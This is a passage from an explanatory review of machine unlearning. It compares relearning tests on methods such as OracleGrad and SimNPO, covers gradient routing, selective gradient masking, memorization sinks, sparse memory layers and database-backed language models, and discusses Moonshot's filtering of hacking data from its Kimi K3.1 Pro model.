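Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the details would come back by briefly training the unlearned models on questions about other people whom the models had memorized. They then asked about each of the 100 forgotten people 200 times, and counted a leak if the model gave the right detail even once. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked email addresses for a large share of these people. Models unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

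The advantage did not extend to every kind of detail. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the retraining as well as OracleGrad did, although its changes were spread almost evenly over right and wrong weights. With MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers, which Boglioni and colleagues treat as an unexplained exception. The larger model generally leaked much less than the smaller one, and they don't know whether this is because of its size or because the test was too weak for it.

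Email addresses are also the easiest of these details to guess, since they often contain part of a person's name. With 200 attempts per person, some leaks may have been lucky guesses. A correct driver's license number is much stronger evidence that the model still holds the information, and for those numbers, knowing where they were stored gave no advantage over SimNPO. The few profiles that leaked after OracleGrad were largely the same ones that leaked after SimNPO, so some profiles may be hard to remove whichever weights an engineer targets.

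Even the result for email addresses doesn't isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their objectives and in how many weights they may change, as well as in where those weights are. A fair comparison would run gradient difference once inside the right masks and once inside wrong masks of the same size, then retrain both models. Lee and colleagues compared right and wrong locations in this way, but measured only what could be extracted after unlearning. LACUNA includes retraining but doesn't test wrong masks.

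The two studies are good evidence that an engineer can stop a model from giving an answer without finding the storage site. Whether targeting that site makes removal last is still open. LACUNA's email results and the invented example with two value vectors both suggest that it can, but the results for license numbers suggest that it often makes little difference.

LACUNA also leaves open whether depth matters, because its masks scatter single weights over nearly all the layers. Guo and colleagues compared layers, but used facts the models had learned in ordinary pretraining. None of these groups ran the direct test, in which researchers would teach copies of a model the same facts in its lower, middle or upper layers until all the copies recalled them equally well. They would then unlearn the facts in the right and the wrong layers, and retrain each copy on some of the facts to see how many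 of the others returned.

A clear result in LACUNA's favor would still be hard to apply to an ordinary model, where nobody has assigned facts to particular weights. Boglioni and colleagues doubt that such models always store memories so compactly. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what a model memorizes to chosen weights or modules during training, so nobody has to search for it later.

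## Can training decide in advance where knowledge goes, so that it can be taken out?

LACUNA confined information to chosen weights in order to build test models. Other researchers have decided in advance where a model will keep certain knowledge so they can delete it later. Some restrict which weights a training example can change. Others give the model a separate place for facts, either inside the network or in a database outside it. A simpler option is to leave the unwanted material out of the training data.

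### Choosing which weights an example can change

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general method for the first approach. Engineers label some of the training data, such as texts about viruses, and reserve a region of the network for it. Every example passes through the whole network as usual, but when training works backwards from the error to the weight changes, a mask limits the changes from labeled examples to the reserved region. After training, the engineers delete that region.

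The mask m acts on a layer's activation a as follows:

output = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a, so the output equals a whatever m is. But training treats stop(a) as a constant, so the error passes back through the activation to the weights that produced it when m is 1 but not when m is 0.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer language model so that, in most layers, predicting the word "California" could change only the weights that feed a single number in the running sum. After training, this number was also closely linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the restriction had never applied to those words. Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this effect, in which knowledge from unlabeled examples is stored in the region reserved for similar, labeled ones.

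Training could put most of the knowledge in a reserved weight even if only some examples are labeled. As an invented example, suppose the score for an answer is the sum of a reserved weight f and an ordinary weight r, which both start at 0, and the score should reach 1. Labeled examples change only f, while unlabeled ones change both weights equally. Training on unlabeled examples alone would bring each weight to 0.5, so deleting f would leave half of the score. But if labeled examples have already raised f to 0.9, unlabeled examples add only 0.05 to each weight, so deleting f would leave a score of 0.05.

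Absorption would be useful because labels are rarely complete. To test it, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They added neurons reserved for the forest stories, deleted them after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some forest stories had no label, this method raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on forest stories more than filtering out the labeled ones did. The advantage remained after retraining on 64 forest stories, but the model also became worse at predicting other stories. When every forest story was labeled, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did only about as well as RMU after a correction for the general damage.

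Absorption also depends on the reserved region being active for unlabeled examples. In a design called DEMix, labeled and unlabeled stories go through separate feed-forward layers, so what the model learns from labeled stories can't reduce the error on unlabeled ones. Deleting the layers for labeled stories made the model worse at forest stories only when all the forest stories had labels.

Cloud and colleagues also tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights, using a mask for only 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons initially harmed the model's performance slightly more on general text than on the biology texts. They then fine-tuned the model on general text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. The lasting effect was small and mostly on biology, where loss remained 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher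 on general text.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, presented an improved version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It masks the changes to the weights themselves, whereas the original method masks the error as it passes back through activations. Labeled examples then can't change any ordinary weights, and the error still reaches every layer. SGTM also switches the reserved weights off for some of the text the model should retain, so that the model learns to work without them:

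| Training text | Reserved weights | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled for removal | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labeled for retention | Off | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabeled | On | All |

In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. Wikipedia's own classifier supplied the topic labels, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Many articles on other topics, such as medicine, also contain some biology, so the labels were imperfect, as they would be in practice.

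They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter left out the biology articles, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well on each kind of text:

| Kind of text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
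| Biology | 99% less | 95–96% less | 95–96% less |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% less | 7% less | 67% less |
| Other topics | 5% less | 10% more | 15% more |

After the deletion, the SGTM model predicted biology text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computation. It was worse at biology than either filtered model but kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strictly filtered one. The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on other topics because they trained for the same number of steps, with more text on those topics replacing what the filter removed. SGTM therefore lowers general ability by about 5% compared with ordinary training, and by more compared with filtering.

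Shilov and colleagues then tested how quickly the models could relearn biology. They retrained each one on an equal mixture of biology and other articles, and counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Model | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then unlearned with RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

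By this measure, deleting the reserved weights worked about as well as never training on biology articles. The comparison slightly favors SGTM, because its model was also a little worse at other topics. When Shilov and colleagues used earlier versions of the filtered models, whose general loss was about the same as the SGTM model's, the SGTM model took only about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, and the researchers suggest that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

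The large difference from RMU is still good evidence that SGTM did more than suppress knowledge of biology. But the test measured how fast the models relearned biology as a whole, so unlike Deeb and Roger's test, it doesn't show whether particular facts survived.

In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage was lower in larger models, though the models tested had only 8 to 64 million weights. Leakage could also be higher for subjects that share most of their vocabulary, because Spanish is easy to tell apart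 from English.

The experiment also supports the absorption explanation. When Shilov and colleagues turned off all masking and measured the gradients, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more strongly than English text. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did at every rate of missing labels they tried, but not when the labels were complete.

### Giving repeated text its own neurons

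Language models often memorize text that appears many times in their training data. Removing the extra copies prevents this, but the model may then learn less from the text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried to remove only the memorized wording and keep what else the model learned from the repeated text.

An initial experiment tested whether memorized text can be removed after ordinary training. One small model saw 100 children's stories 128 times each, and another saw stories with random strings of tokens attached. Two methods for finding and deleting the neurons responsible for memorization damaged the model's general ability more when the memorized text was natural than when it was random. Memorized stories seem to depend partly on the same neurons as ordinary language.

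Ghosal and colleagues reserved neurons in advance with a simple form of gradient masking, which let repeated text change only one group of neurons and other text change only the rest. The model generalized worse than after ordinary training, because most of its neurons never learned from the repeated text. Deleting the reserved neurons then did further damage, because the others had adapted to them during training. SGTM tries to prevent this damage by switching off the reserved weights for some of the retained text.

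Memorization sinks instead let all text change a shared group of neurons, 70% of each feed-forward layer in the small model. The remaining 30% are the sinks. Each text's identification number determines which sinks are active, so every copy of a story uses the same ones, while most other texts leave many of those inactive. After training, the researchers delete all the sinks.

The method relies on interference to make the shared neurons forget a story, since nothing directly stops them from memorizing it. Between two copies of the story, the model trains on many other texts, which disturb what the shared neurons learned about the story's exact wording. The story's sinks are inactive for much of this training, so they keep more of what they learned. When the story appears again, the sinks already help predict it, which leaves less error for the shared neurons to learn from. Training keeps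 reinforcing what many texts have in common, such as grammar, in the shared neurons.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. In ordinary models, the loss was much lower on repeated stories than on new ones, a sign of memorization. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of this gap. The models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did, and at least as well as models trained without the repeated copies.

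The remaining gap suggests that the shared neurons still held some of the repeated text. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test whether determined attempts could extract that text. In small experiments, the method still worked when 10% of the copies had the wrong identification number, but it worked much less well at 50%.

Shilov and colleagues tried a version of SGTM that masks much the same weights as memorization sinks. It did less damage to general knowledge than full SGTM but gave a worse trade-off when removing biology. The two methods have different aims. With memorization sinks, Ghosal and colleagues want the shared neurons to learn as much as possible from the repeated text except its exact wording, whereas SGTM is meant to keep all biology out of the ordinary weights.

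### Memory layers with a million slots

Another way to keep facts apart is to build the network so that each input uses very few of its weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one of the 22 feed-forward layers in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer. This layer works much like the key-value memory that Geva and colleagues described, but it has a million slots. It performs four lookups for each token, and each lookup uses only the 32 slots whose keys fit best.

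Some slots help with almost any text, so changing every slot that a new fact uses would still cause forgetting. Lin and colleagues therefore change only the slots that are unusually active for the new fact. They score each slot by

(reads of the slot / all reads) × log((B + 1) / (Bᵢ + 1))

Reads are counted in the current batch of training text, B is the number of batches of general text, and Bᵢ is how many of them use slot i. With 1,000 general batches, a slot that all of them use scores zero. If only nine use it, the logarithm is about 4.6. Lin and colleagues train the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and freeze the rest of the model.

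Learning 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, lowered the model's score on other factual questions by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with low-rank adapters and 11% with the memory layer. The memory layer learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

A single fact still occupied many slots. Typically, 100 to 500 slots were active both for every wording of a fact and for the question about it. The name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* had 169 such slots, but changing 25 slots was enough for the model to learn the answer.

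In May 2026, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, got a less favorable result with a small model that had been built without memory layers. They added memory layers beside three of its feed-forward layers and trained it on medical exam questions:

| Training method | Medical questions | General trivia |
|---|---|---|
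| None | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| Low-rank adapters | 39.0% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% |

The memory layers almost eliminated forgetting, but the model also learned less. A variant that learned more scored 37.8% on the medical questions but fell to 22.3% on trivia. So some of the protection may come from learning less, and not only from keeping the changes in a few slots.

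Neither study tried to delete a fact. An engineer could record which slots changed for each fact and restore their old values. This would exactly undo the most recent fact, since everything else stays frozen. But if later facts had changed the same slots, restoring the old values would damage those facts too.

### Keeping facts in a database

A limited memory language model keeps facts in a database outside its weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that learn to look facts up from the start of training. The researchers annotated the whole training text to produce 54.6 million facts, each with a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "John Doe", "lives in" and "Tokyo". When a model needs a fact, it writes a query with special tokens and continues from the answer it receives. An engineer can remove a fact by deleting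 its entry from the database.

A newer version, *Co-LMLM* (2026), passed a standard unlearning test after the researchers deleted entries from its memory. On the forgotten examples, it showed no statistically significant difference from a model that had never learned them, and it kept its general ability. In the same comparison, NPO caused some loss of general ability.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (July 2026) examined what remains after a deletion. They used one model with 382 million weights, the original database and twelve small ones of their own. In 12,228 tests, they deleted a fact, including entries that stated it under other names, and asked the model about it with the database on and off.

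With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With it on, the model did so 0.7% of the time for the original database and up to 13.6% for the others. In nearly all of these cases, the model got the answer from another entry. For example, after the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, another still listed Washington, D.C., as the seat of the United States government. The software also returned the closest entry when none was a good match, which probably made such cases more common.

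With databases of that kind, the deletions lowered the share of questions the model answered correctly from about 33% to 13.6%, so it kept about two-fifths of its accuracy. With the original database, accuracy fell from about 46% to 1%.

The 0.11% figure is encouraging, but it measures recall, and Raeesi and Roed didn't test for hidden knowledge by retraining the model. When a lookup fails, the model receives the word "unknown", which may make it less likely to use whatever knowledge its weights hold. A larger model might also memorize more facts even with a database.

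### Leaving the data out

Filtering training data avoids the need to delete knowledge later, but a model can sometimes acquire an ability without the data most directly related to it. A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding material.

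The cuts had a limited effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without them solved 90.5% of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

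Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts couldn't remove anything K3 had already learned. The test therefore doesn't show what filtering from the start would do. It also depends heavily on general skill, because the model receives the program's source code and a hint, then has to work out an attack (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A model that has become better at reading and writing code will probably do better even without more training on hacking.

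A model that never saw "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can't work out his city unless other texts reveal it. Biology can be partly inferred, since some of it follows from chemistry and medicine. The strict filter in Shilov and colleagues' experiment removed those subjects too, which greatly reduced what the model knew about them.

Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing could remove a narrower set of abilities than filtering would have to. They acknowledge that removing an ability may still unavoidably harm others that depend on it. A user can also put the missing information into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

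### Knowing beforehand what to remove

Filtering, gradient routing and SGTM all require engineers to choose what to remove before training. If John Doe asks a company to delete his address a year later, none of them helps unless the company had already reserved weights for him or for a group that includes him.

Labels are also expensive and often wrong. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents but discards over 8% of the training data, and more than half of what it discards is harmless. SGTM makes missed documents less harmful, but engineers still have to find enough examples for absorption to work.

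Reserved weights also limit how much the model can learn before the deletion. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a company could produce two models from a single training run, a complete one for approved users and one without the dangerous knowledge for everyone else. However, with the settings that removed biology best, even the complete model performed on biology like an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. They then reserved more feed-forward units and let biology text change some shared weights as well. This reduced the complete model's shortfall from 85% to 30%, but the shortfall after the deletion also fell, to 88%, which means that more biology remained in the other weights.

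Memorization sinks require only a consistent way to recognize copies of the same text, not a judgment about which texts are harmful. But texts share sinks, so deleting one text's sinks could affect other texts. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, small models also lost more of their general ability than large ones did.

A database is the most flexible choice for facts, because an engineer can decide at any time which entries to delete. But someone has to annotate the facts in the training text, and deleting a fact later means deleting every entry that reveals it. A database is also much less suited to skills. Lin and colleagues doubt that looking things up would work well for reasoning and coding, and no single entry would contain the ability to find a flaw in a program.
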